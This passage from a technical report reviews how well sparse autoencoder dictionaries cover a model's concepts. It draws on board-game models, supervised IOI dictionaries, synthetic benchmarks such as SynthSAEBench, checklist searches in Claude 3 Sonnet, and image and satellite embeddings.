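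A dictionary does score worse on these tests if it lacks a concept they cover. If it had no latents for the languages of cities, swapping latents could not reliably change French to Japanese, so the Cause score for that attribute would be close to zero. The model might also lose the information that Parisians speak French, because SAEBench's version of RAVEL discards the reconstruction error. That would lower the Isolation scores for the other city attributes. In SCR, the biased classifier would change little if the dictionary had no gender latents.

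As with probing, averaging shrinks these effects. RAVEL scores are typically around 0.6. If a dictionary lost the language attribute entirely, its language score would fall to about 0.5, but the average over six attributes would fall by less than 0.02.

A gap within an attribute is even harder to see. The cities in the full RAVEL dataset lie in 158 countries. If the cities were spread evenly and the dictionary lacked a latent for one country, only about 1.3% of base and source pairs would involve that country. Cause for "country" would fall by at most 0.013, and the six-attribute average by about 0.001. Most countries with few cities would affect the scores even less. Finding the gap would require separate results for each country.

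High scores also need checking. Later work found two of SAEBench's intervention scores unreliable, and partly random dictionaries matched trained ones at causal editing. But if swapping latents reliably makes the model place Paris in Japan and still say that Parisians speak French, that result, with suitable controls, is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the model uses what the latents represent.

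But that evidence covers very few concepts. RAVEL has 23 attributes, of which SAEBench uses six. SAEBench's other intervention tests add gender, sentiment, dangerous biology, 11 professions and 10 product categories. That makes about 30 concepts, while the dictionaries have tens of thousands of latents. For example, the lack of a latent for sarcasm would not lower any of the scores.

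## How many true features are recovered when the truth is known?

When researchers know which features a dictionary should contain, the share it recovers ranges from almost none to almost all, and a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a high share. Researchers can either study a real model on a subject so narrow that they can list the relevant facts and check that the model holds them, or generate artificial activations from directions they chose. Both methods supply the denominator of the coverage formula, the total number of true features, which is unknown for ordinary text.

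### Board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested dictionaries on two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games. The models learn to predict the next move from earlier ones, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and are never given the board. But linear probes can read the position of the pieces from the activations almost perfectly, so the researchers know both what is on the board and that the model holds this information.

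Their list of concepts has one entry for each type of piece on each square. Chess has 64 squares and 12 types of piece, which makes 768 concepts, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello also has 64 squares but only two types of piece, which makes 128 concepts.

The first score is called coverage. It treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector that answers yes when its activation exceeds some fraction $t$ of its maximum. For each concept $g$ in the list $G$, the researchers find the latent and threshold with the best F1 score, then average over concepts:

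$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(\text{latent } i \text{ at threshold } t;\; g)$$

The second score, board reconstruction, combines the predictions of multiple latents. On 1,000 games, the researchers look for latents that correctly indicate some piece at least 95% of the times they fire. On 1,000 other games, they predict a piece wherever at least one of its latents fires, and calculate the F1 score of the predicted board.

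| Best result | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary of a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(An appendix to the paper gives lower figures for chess, 0.41 and 0.67, and doesn't explain the difference.)

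Board reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents stand for combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different 9% of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no other positions. Coverage uses only the best single latent, which has an F1 of 0.17. Board reconstruction can use any number of latents for one concept, and together the ten find 90% of the knights, for an F1 of 0.95.

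The coverage score is also an average, not a share of concepts that pass a threshold. A score of 0.48 could come from perfect latents for about half the concepts and none for the rest, or from a mediocre latent for every concept.

A latent that always fires is useless, but its F1 is above zero because it has perfect recall and its precision equals the concept's frequency. For a concept that is true 35% of the time, its F1 is 0.52. Karvonen and colleagues also tested strategic concepts, such as whether the player to move can give check. The best latent for that concept scored 0.54 in the trained model and 0.52 in the random one, so the 0.54 is weak evidence that the latent captured the concept. The best latent for whether the player is in check scored 1.00 in the trained model and 0.13 in the random one.

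Some of the strategic concepts may not belong on the list. Linear probes for forks, in which one piece attacks two others, reached an F1 of only 0.68, so the model may not represent forks as a direction. The dictionaries' coverage score of 0.38 for forks is therefore weak evidence that they missed something the model represents.

A poorly chosen list of true features can also inflate the results. The researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares, because anyone who knows how far the game has gone can guess most of them. When they included these pieces, the board reconstruction score for a dictionary of the first layer rose from 0.01 to 0.52, although that layer contains very little information about the board.

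The study also compared dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents. The two widths did equally well on loss recovered and L0, but the wider dictionaries had better coverage and board reconstruction.

### Supervised dictionaries

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) constructed their own ground truth for one language task. GPT-2 small is given a sentence that names two people, one of them twice, and has to supply the name that comes next. In "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a book to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and John is the subject. Earlier research had found which parts of the model solve this task and suggested that they use three facts: the indirect object's name, the subject's name and which of the two comes first.

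The researchers gave each possible value of each fact its own direction. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximate any activation as

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Changing Mary to Anna means subtracting Mary's direction from the activation and adding Anna's. More than 80% of the time, the model gave the same answer after such an edit as it did when the whole activation was replaced by one from a sentence that really had the other name. A sparse dictionary that works therefore exists for this task, and the question is whether an SAE finds it.

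The SAEs only partly succeeded. Those trained on sentences from the task could be used to change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but this required changing more latents than with the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on web text often required changes to 32 or more latents and did no better than SAEs trained on the task with their directions fixed at random values.

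The clearest gap was in one attention head, where the activation contains both names. Removing either name's component changed the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount, so both matter. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs there with a wide range of settings and counted how many names had a latent with an F1 above 0.5 in each role. Often all 216 names had such a latent for the indirect object, but never more than 22 had one for the subject. At best, the SAEs had latents for 238 of the 432 concepts, or 55%.

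A shortage of latents can't explain this, since the largest of these dictionaries had 8,192 and the supervised one needs only about 500 directions. A shortage of data can't explain it either, because the 100,000 training examples outnumbered the possible combinations of names and order. The researchers suspected that the SAEs were learning indirect objects at the expense of subjects because the indirect objects' directions were slightly longer, an effect they call feature occlusion. When they shrank the indirect object's component in the activations, the SAEs found more subjects.

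The same effect appeared in artificial data, although it faded at a lower F1 threshold. So the weaker concepts there did have latents, but those latents tracked them badly.

SAEs also made the opposite mistake, often splitting the order of the names, which has only two values, among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with no obvious pattern. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations from two overlapping clusters. At every sparsity penalty they tried, a dictionary with 1,000 randomly drawn directions had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with one latent per cluster. More data wouldn't help in such a case, because the wrong dictionary has the lower training loss.

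The researchers acknowledge that the supervised dictionary isn't the only possible standard for scoring an SAE. The model might, for instance, represent names in overlapping groups, and an SAE that found those groups would score badly because they don't match the human-specified features.

### Synthetic activations

With synthetic data there is no doubt about the answer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions $a_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

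$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, a_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if true feature $i$ is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features are active at once. The researchers gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the true number of features and the average number active.

To measure recovery, they compared each true feature with the closest direction in the dictionary:

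$$\text{recovery}(a_i) = \max_j \cos(a_i, d_j)$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common cut-off for recovery is 0.8.

In the first experiment, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to find nearly every feature, and the other three designs failed because of how they learn.

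Real dictionaries contain a few common latents and many rare ones, so the second experiment varied how often features fired, from about 6% of activations to 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

How bad this is depends on whether rare features count as much as common ones. A dictionary that recovered exactly the most frequent 8% of these features would account for about 55% of all firings, and one that recovered the most frequent 43% would account for nearly 99%.

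Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents per activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than the other designs' softer limits. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

### SynthSAEBench

Real concepts aren't independent. Every golden retriever is a dog, and words about courts tend to appear with words about crimes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger synthetic test that includes such relations. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Of these features, 10,880 form trees in which a specific feature can fire only when its more general parent does, and only one child of each parent can fire at a time. The test also includes weak random correlations among the features.

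The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made it too narrow on purpose, because they assume that a real language model has more features than its dictionary has latents.

They report two main scores besides explained variance. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With $L$ latents and $N$ true features,

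$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} |\cos(a_i, d_j)|$$

The other score, F1, measures how well each latent's firing matches that of the true feature with the most similar direction, averaged over latents. MCC, by contrast, measures whether the latents point in the right directions.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but their reconstructions were poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly on all the main scores. No design came near a perfect F1 at any L0 between 15 and 45. Letting more latents fire raised recall but lowered precision.

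For comparison, logistic regression probes trained on the same activations to detect the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 of 0.97. The latents' average covers a different set of features, because each latent is scored against the feature it resembles most. But the probe results show that the activations contain enough information to detect at least those 4,096 features almost perfectly.

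Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. This design has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains until it reaches its limit on the number of latents.

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructed so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, which makes their directions overlap more by chance. As the overlaps grew, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while the other designs explained less, but its MCC and F1 fell. It seems to use the overlaps to fit the activation without finding the features that produced it. A developer who had only the reconstruction score would have picked matching pursuit as the best design.

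### What each score divides by

A high MCC doesn't mean high coverage. If the dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, MCC divides by the number of latents, so the features left over don't count. Here are four imaginary dictionaries for the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench:

| Dictionary | MCC | F1 | Share of true features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents, each a different true feature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
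| 4,096 latents, each a different true feature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 1,024 latents, each a different true feature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.25% |
| 4,096 latents, four copies each of 1,024 true features | about 0.35 | 1.0 | 6.25% |

MCC penalises the copies, because only one copy can pair with each feature and the others must pair with features they barely resemble. But it gives a perfect score to a dictionary that lacks 15 out of every 16 features. The average F1 penalises neither missing features nor copies. SynthSAEBench also reports uniqueness, the number of distinct features that are the closest match to at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Uniqueness would reveal the copies but not the missing features.

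Deleting a latent from the second dictionary would leave its MCC and F1 at 1.0. A missing feature lowers MCC only if the dictionary has at least as many latents as there are true features, because only then does MCC divide by the number of features.

Korznikov and colleagues scored each true feature separately. If a feature's only latent disappears, that feature's score falls to whatever the next closest direction gives by chance, and the share recovered falls by $1/N$. This share is the coverage fraction defined at the start of the report, with a cosine threshold of 0.8.

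However, a cosine does not measure when a latent fires. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the "starts with S" latent kept exactly the right direction but stopped firing on "short". The recovery measure would count it as perfect. It would count the "short" feature as missing, because that feature's latent had become an equal mixture of the two directions, with a cosine of only 0.71 to each, even though it still fired on exactly the right word. A thorough test would therefore require both the right direction and the right firing for every true feature.

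MCC and F1 can also move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more, MCC rose for every design while F1 fell. Strong activations made the directions easier to learn, but weak activations became hard to distinguish from chance overlaps.

### Feature hedging

A narrow dictionary can mix features that don't have their own latents into the latents it does have. Chanin and others called this feature hedging in earlier work.

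Suppose two true features have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1. Feature $b$ fires on 80% of the occasions when $a$ fires, and never otherwise. The dictionary has room for one latent, which fires at strength 1 whenever $a$ is present:

| Direction of the latent | Error when both fire (80%) | Error when only $a$ fires (20%) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
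| $a + 0.8b$ | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The mixture cuts the error by four fifths, so training favours it. But its cosine is 0.78 with $a$ and 0.62 with $b$, so neither feature counts as recovered at a cut-off of 0.8. If the latent had ignored $b$, the dictionary would have recovered $a$, but its reconstruction would have been much worse.

Hedging happens when $b$ has no latent of its own, so a wider dictionary should reduce it. Absorption requires the specific concept to have a latent, and it gets worse as the dictionary gets wider. A developer therefore can't expect to remove both just by choosing the right number of latents.

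In SynthSAEBench, stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, and slightly lowered F1. We would expect this if the dictionaries were mixing correlated features. The effect was small, probably because the trees and the overlaps between directions cause bigger problems.

### Why the two studies disagree about Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs did best in SynthSAEBench but recovered less than a tenth of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with varied frequencies. TopK did best in that experiment. SynthSAEBench tested BatchTopK but not plain TopK, so the studies don't contradict each other about TopK, though they differ about whether Matryoshka SAEs have a clear advantage over BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

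| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Features active at once | 20 | 34 |
| Rarest features fire on | about 1 activation in 316,000 | about 1 activation in 2,000 |
| Relations between features | None | Trees and weak correlations |
| What the main scores average over | True features | Latents, or pairs of latents and features |

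Hierarchy is probably the most important difference. Matryoshka training protects general features, which helps when some features are more general than others. If all the features are independent, there are no general ones to protect, and forcing a few latents to reconstruct everything may cause them to mix features.

With only one latent for every four features, a SynthSAEBench dictionary could get a perfect MCC by learning a quarter of the features and ignoring the rare ones. The same strategy would score 25% in the other study. A Matryoshka SAE's MCC and F1 therefore don't show what share of the 16,384 features it recovered, except that at most 4,096 could have a latent of their own.

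Korznikov's features also interfere with each other more. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 add noise along any one feature's direction that is typically $\sqrt{19/100}$, or 0.44, times the strength of a single feature. With 34 active in 768 dimensions, the noise is about 0.21 times that strength.

Matryoshka kept its lead in SynthSAEBench even with changes to the strength of the correlations, how often features fired and the depth of the trees, so these details probably don't explain the disagreement. Settling it would require removing the trees or widening the dictionary to 16,384 latents, then scoring recovery for every true feature.

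### Does synthetic data assume the answer?

Synthetic tests assume the linear representation hypothesis, building every activation as a sum of a few fixed directions. SAEs depend on the same hypothesis, but real models may only partly follow it. None of these tests includes anything like the circle that some models use to represent the days of the week.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this makes the test a lower bound, because if SAEs fail even when the hypothesis is true by construction, they are very unlikely to succeed on a real model. The test also rules out the common excuse that SAEs do badly on language models only because the models don't represent concepts as directions.

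The reply is convincing as long as the synthetic data is no harder than real data in other ways, but it may be harder. Random directions overlap by chance, while a trained network can arrange its features to reduce interference, as in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only increase the difficulty, since three of their four designs failed even with independent features. But SynthSAEBench is more realistic in that its features are not independent, and Matryoshka SAEs did well on it, though the scoring was more lenient.

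The right difficulty is unknown because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they relate to each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but the billion is a guess.

The benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in real models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on most tests despite poor reconstruction, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equal, and ordinary probes beat latents. These similarities make the data more credible for comparing designs, and researchers have also used it to check other metrics. But they don't show that the percentages carry over to real models, so an F1 of 0.88 on synthetic features doesn't mean that the latents of a real model's dictionary detect its concepts equally well.

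The board-game and GPT-2 tests partly avoid the objection because they use trained models and first check that the information is present in a linear form. They also found gaps. Their weakness is that they cover only chess pieces and names in one kind of sentence.

Success on synthetic data is harder to interpret than failure. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but only 43% when their frequencies varied. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random TopK dictionaries scored about as well as fully trained ones, as with the other designs. They suspect that TopK did better on the synthetic data because that data was simple. They can't confirm this with the scores available for real activations, because those scores don't measure how many true features a dictionary recovers.

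## What share of a checklist of known concepts does a dictionary contain?

The share depends on how common the listed concepts are, how many latents the dictionary has and what counts as a match. In the best-known count, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found latents for about 60% of the London boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. Some dictionaries get higher shares, but these can be misleading. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how many of 159 map categories, such as cropland and lakes, dictionaries could detect in satellite data. Their trained SAEs detected 70–92% of the categories, but an untrained dictionary of random directions detected 75%.

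A checklist is the most direct way to estimate coverage, the share of the model's concepts that the dictionary represents. Researchers list some concepts, check that the model has them, look for a latent that matches each one and count the matches. Each listed concept without a latent lowers the count by one, unless another latent passes as a match. Researchers can also see which concepts are missing, which they can't learn from an average score.

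### Searching Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries

Probing requires labelled texts for every concept. Templeton and colleagues used a quicker method that requires only the concept's name:

1. Give the model a phrase that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents are active on the last token.
2. Keep the five latents with the highest activations.
3. Have Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each of the five fires on.
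4. Have a person read the descriptions and decide whether any of them gives the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to.

The last step involves fine distinctions. A description of "mid-20th century physicists" that gave Feynman as an example would not count as a match, but one that said "especially" Feynman would narrowly count as one.

The researchers confirmed that Claude could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. London has 32 boroughs, so 60% of them is about 19. Even if the boroughs were a random sample of similar places, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points.

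This matching rule can count a concept that the dictionary represents badly, because the latent only has to fire on one short prompt and might miss most other mentions of the concept. The rule can also exclude a good latent, such as one that ranks sixth on the prompt. Wrong descriptions can cause both kinds of error, because the person judges the description and not the text where the latent fires. For example, an automated description linked the latent for places in Italy to researchers, so that latent would have failed this test. The true share of boroughs could therefore be higher or lower than 60%.

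### Rare concepts need wider dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues also tested four larger categories of 100–200 concepts each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose both common and rare concepts, with one-word names that have few other common meanings. To estimate how often each concept occurred, they searched for its name in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. This overestimates the frequency of a few concepts, such as the element lead, because "lead" is also a verb.

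In all four categories, wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was also similar across categories. It was slightly lower than one divided by the number of live latents, those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens:

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

| Width of dictionary | Live latents | Frequency for a 50% chance of a latent |
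|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | about once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | about once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | about 12 million | about once in 12 million tokens |

The widest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones, so it reached concepts only about four times rarer.

For each of three dictionaries, the researchers plotted a concept's chance of having a latent against the concept's frequency. When they multiplied the frequencies by each dictionary's number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided, so the chance depended mostly on this product. The shared curve is roughly S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and the chance reaches 50% when the product is slightly below 1.

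Templeton and colleagues speculate that this may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary has one latent for each of the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Doubling the number of live latents would halve the minimum frequency for a concept to be included.

### A concept that appears once in a billion tokens

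Suppose the name of a small town appears once in a billion tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including the town. That is 83 times as many live latents as the widest dictionary had. If 65% of the latents were still dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total.

It would also need more training data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so 83 times as many latents and 83 times as much data would take about 7,000 times as much computation.

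The model itself might know the town well. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, its name would appear about 10,000 times.

This is a long extrapolation from three dictionaries, and it may be optimistic. The share of dead latents rose from 2% to 35% to 65% as the dictionaries got wider, so a dictionary with 3 billion latents might have far fewer than a billion live ones. However, a combination of broader latents could identify the town even if the town has no latent of its own.

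### Training a dictionary on one subject

A dictionary may need fewer latents to include a rare concept if that concept is more common in the dictionary's training text. Suppose a physics term appears once in 100 million tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of physics text. If the same rule holds, a dictionary trained on physics text would need about 100,000 live latents for an even chance of including the term.

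This assumes that the relevant frequency is how often a concept appears in the dictionary's training text, not the model's. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two because they trained their dictionaries on a text mixture very similar to Claude's. In the physics experiment by Muhamed and colleagues, described earlier, changing only the dictionary's training text let it represent many rare words it had missed before. At least some of those words had therefore been missing because of the dictionary's training text, not the model's.

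The method needs only a small sample of text to start. Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to search a general web collection, and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related text. Searching by meaning produced better dictionaries than searching for shared words. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on physics papers but worsened them on physics questions and instructions, which suggests that the dictionary was learning the papers' style as well as their subject.

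They also tested whether a specialised dictionary was more useful for removing gender from a classifier of professors and nurses. This time they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens and fine-tuned the dictionaries for every layer of Pythia-70M. The main score was the classifier's accuracy on its worst group among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Dictionaries | Latents in each | Worst-group accuracy after removing gender |
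|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 32,768 | 88.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of the width | 4,096 | 48.6% |
| Cut, then fine-tuned on biographies | 4,096 | 78.8% |

For this task, the small specialised dictionaries did slightly better than general ones eight times as wide. The specialised full-width dictionaries had 908 latents active above a low threshold, compared with 602 for the general ones. But we can't tell from this how many concepts they gained, since several new latents could share one concept. The specialised dictionaries' advantage at full width nearly disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing gender, with worst-group accuracies of 89.5% and 89.0%.

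Both experiments date from 2024 and used small models. They also started from a subject that someone had chosen, and a dictionary specialised in physics can't help a researcher who doesn't know that the gap is in chemistry.

### Matches that happen by chance

Image datasets can provide long checklists because people have already labelled what the pictures show. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds labelled with features of their appearance, such as a striped belly, and photographs of everyday scenes labelled with objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn images into vectors.

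For each label, they looked for the latent with the highest F1 score, counting any activation above zero as a prediction that the label applies. Because a dictionary may split a concept across several latents, they also tried groups of up to three. The procedure picks the best latent, sets aside the photographs on which it fires, and then picks the latent that best matches the label on the remaining photographs. It stops early if adding another latent would not raise the group's F1 score.

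A wide dictionary offers more chances for a false match. Suppose a test has 20 photographs, ten of them with a striped bird. A latent that fires at random on half of all photographs will agree with at least 15 of the labels about 2% of the time. With 100 such latents, there is an 88% chance that at least one will do so. More photographs would make these accidents rarer, but Klotz and colleagues still found that the scores of untrained SAEs rose with width. They therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size:

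$$\Delta\text{match} = \text{mean } F_1 \text{ (trained)} - \text{mean } F_1 \text{ (untrained)}$$

After this correction, groups still scored higher than single latents, which supports the idea that the dictionaries had split some concepts. But wider dictionaries weren't always better. On the bird photographs with CLIP, BatchTopK scored best with 512 latents and Matryoshka with 256. Every design scored well below ordinary linear probes, so the dictionaries presented only part of CLIP's information about the birds. These scores are averages, so they don't show what share of the labels had a good match.

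A latent can also match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labeled concept, such as a background. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. In one pair, a bird's breast changed from plain to spotted while its pose and the background stayed the same. A latent that represents spotted breasts should switch on when the spots appear.

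With TopK dictionaries on the bird photographs, matching scores rose until the width reached 2,048, but the response to the edited pictures peaked at a much smaller width and then fell sharply. Some of the extra latents matched in wider dictionaries therefore probably didn't represent the labelled features. On everyday scenes, the response also fell in the widest dictionaries for every design except Matryoshka. These results come from image models, so the best widths may be quite different for language models, but accidental matches are a risk for any checklist.

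### Using the same rule for every representation

Researchers often ask whether a dictionary covers more concepts than the activations it came from. The comparison is fair only if they apply the same matching rule to both. Benson and colleagues show why in their study of AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land.

Their checklist came from 14 published maps of features such as land cover, roads, landforms and soil. They counted a category as covered if any single latent separated it from everything else with an AUC of at least 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. A latent that switched off for the category also counted. They applied the same rule to the 64 original numbers and to principal components, which describe the same data along the perpendicular directions in which it varies most. They repeated the count with a stricter threshold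 of 0.65.

| Representation | Numbers or latents | Categories covered, AUC ≥ 0.60 | Categories covered, AUC ≥ 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 64 | 151 of 159 | 147 of 159 |
| Principal components | 64 | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 1,024 | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 1,024 | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 1,024 | 111 | 87 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 1,024 | 129 | 110 |
| Random directions, no training | 1,024 | 120 | 88 |

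Suppose the researchers had instead credited each number or latent with only the one category it detected best. The original embedding could then have covered at most 64 of the 159 categories, or 40%, because it has only 64 numbers. An SAE with 1,024 latents could have covered all 159, so it would have looked much better than the embedding purely because of the rule.

The original embedding can score high without having a separate number for each category. Benson and colleagues sorted the categories into 20 broad groups, and a typical number in the embedding matched 12 of them, so a high value might indicate water, cropland or a road. The SAE latents were much more specific, so a rule that required each match to be exclusive would probably favour them. But the latents of the random dictionary with a trained encoder were about as specific as those of the trained SAEs.

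Even a rule that is the same for everyone can suit one kind of representation better. Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of lake pixels and nowhere else. When neither pixel in a pair activates the latent, AUC counts the comparison as a tie worth half a point, so

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2}$$

If the latent fires on 20% of lake pixels, its AUC is 0.60, which fails the stricter threshold even though the latent fires only on lakes. One of the embedding's original numbers could pass that threshold if its average was only about half a standard deviation higher on lakes than elsewhere, assuming its values are normally distributed.

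With 16 of 1,024 latents active on each pixel, the average latent fires on 1.6% of pixels. The rule therefore excludes many precise latents that each cover part of a category. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 removed four categories from the original embedding's total and 24 from the BatchTopK SAE's. Each figure also comes from one training run, so small gaps, such as 140 against 129, may be due to chance.

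### What the list leaves out

A list contains only concepts its authors thought of. The four categories in the Claude study also contained only things with one-word names. Templeton and colleagues found latents for more abstract concepts, such as sarcasm, but searching for the word "sarcasm" doesn't show how common sarcasm is, so we don't know whether the link between frequency and width holds for these concepts.

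A checklist also can't be used to evaluate latents that match nothing on it. In the Matryoshka SAE for satellite data, 672 latents did better than chance on at least one category, but 80% of them matched none of the 20 groups. Benson and colleagues note that such a latent may represent something missing from the maps, or may not represent anything a person would name.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, therefore treat human labels as a partial reference. They take concept directions from a concept bottleneck model, an image classifier that first predicts human-labelled concepts and then uses them to choose a category. For each direction $v$, they ask whether a few of the SAE's directions can approximate it:

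$$v \approx \sum_i \alpha_i d_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

Most of the weights $\alpha_i$ should be zero, and an SAE isn't penalized for containing concepts outside the labelled set. But Rocchi and colleagues argue that if it can't recover any of the labelled concepts, there is reason to doubt the whole dictionary, which would make failing a checklist stronger evidence than passing one.

The bigger problem is that SAEs may be most useful for concepts that aren't on any list. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues separate tasks in which a researcher starts with a concept, such as detecting harmful requests, from tasks in which the researcher has to find the concept, such as learning what makes people click on news headlines.

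In the headline study, researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from several other methods, including topic models and simply prompting a language model, and people rated them as more helpful.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a limited sense. A researcher may know the concept of surprise but not know that surprise predicts clicks. Checklists of known concepts are therefore more relevant to discovery than they might seem, because many of the concepts that turn out to be predictive could be ones that someone might have listed.

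Peng and colleagues also point out that researchers can check a concept after finding it. If a latent leads them to suspect that surprise attracts readers, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the latent. It then matters little that the latent missed some surprising headlines. But if the dictionary has no latent for surprise, it won't lead them to the idea.

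When the goal is discovery, fairly inaccurate latents can count as matches, but the checklist needs to cover a wide range of concepts. A researcher studying headlines could list features that earlier studies had linked to clicks and check what share of them the SAE finds without being given the list. That share would be a reasonable estimate for other concepts only if they were about as common and as easy to represent as those on the list.

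Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important. If a monitor has to catch requests about nerve agents, it hardly matters whether the dictionary has latents for the London boroughs. The monitor's checklist can therefore be short, but the rule for matching latents to concepts has to be strict.

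## Do other dictionaries of the same model find concepts that this one missed?

Other dictionaries of the same model usually contain latents that this one lacks. Some represent information that this dictionary missed, while others divide information it already captures in a different way. Comparing dictionaries requires no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody would have thought to test for. But it can't reveal a concept that all the dictionaries lack.

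### Moving latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of different widths using a method called stitching, which adds one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably had most of that information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

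They trained eight ReLU dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Trying every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they looked for a quicker way to tell which latents to add. When they added latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, the effect on the error depended on the cosine between the new latent's direction and the closest direction already there. Latents with a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and the others tended to increase it.

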